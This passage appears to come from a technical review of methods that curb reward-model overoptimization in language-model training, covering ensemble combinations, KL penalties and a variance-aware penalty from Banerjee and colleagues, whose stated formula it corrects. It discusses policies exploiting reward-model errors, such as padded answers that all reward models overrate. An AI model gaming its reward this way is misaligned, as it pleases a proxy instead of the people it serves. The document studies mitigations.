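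The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. They showed no overoptimization when the reward models' scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance. With noisy labels, taking the mean did lead to overoptimization, although all three methods finished up to about 75% above the average result from a single reward model. Best-of-n depends only on how the responses rank, so a saturating transform of a single model's score could not have produced these gains. Penalizing disagreement between reward models is therefore a different remedy from transforming one model's score.

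With PPO, the conservative combinations reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) accounts for reward uncertainty in the KL penalty instead. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with identical settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Their method multiplies the penalty on each response by the variance σ² of its estimated reward, so it penalises moving towards uncertain responses more heavily.

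They give the solution as π0 · exp(r/(βσ²)), with r the average score. That formula can't be right in general, because adding ten points to every score would change it, although the constant has no effect on which policy is best. Solving the problem directly gives

π(y) = π0(y) · exp((r − μ)/(βσ²) − 1),

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. An extra point of score then shifts the log-odds by 1/(βσ²), so a response with four times the variance gets a quarter of the push. LSC and PAR weaken the push where the score is high, while this method weakens it where the reward models disagree.

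Banerjee and colleagues also prove, for a closely related method, that accounting for variance never makes a policy more likely to do worse than the base policy. The proof assumes that the errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and known variances. In a simulation with three possible responses, the ordinary method did worse than the base policy in 39% of 1,000 trials, and the variance-aware method did worse in 0.15%.

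For language models, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with variance-aware PPO for every combination of model and reward source. True reward varied less among the variance-aware policies. This measures spread between training runs, whereas LSC's risk aversion concerns spread between scores. Some of the reduction may come from a stronger KL penalty. Their published algorithm uses a KL coefficient of 1 for ordinary PPO and σ² for the variance-aware version. In some experiments, a language model gave each text a range of plausible ratings between 1 and 100. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times as strong and keeps the policy much closer to the base model.

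Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. Models trained on the same comparisons from the same starting point are likely to have many errors in common. If all ten models overrate padded answers by three points, the variance of their scores for those answers can be close to zero, and variance-aware training will favour those answers more strongly than ordinary training would.
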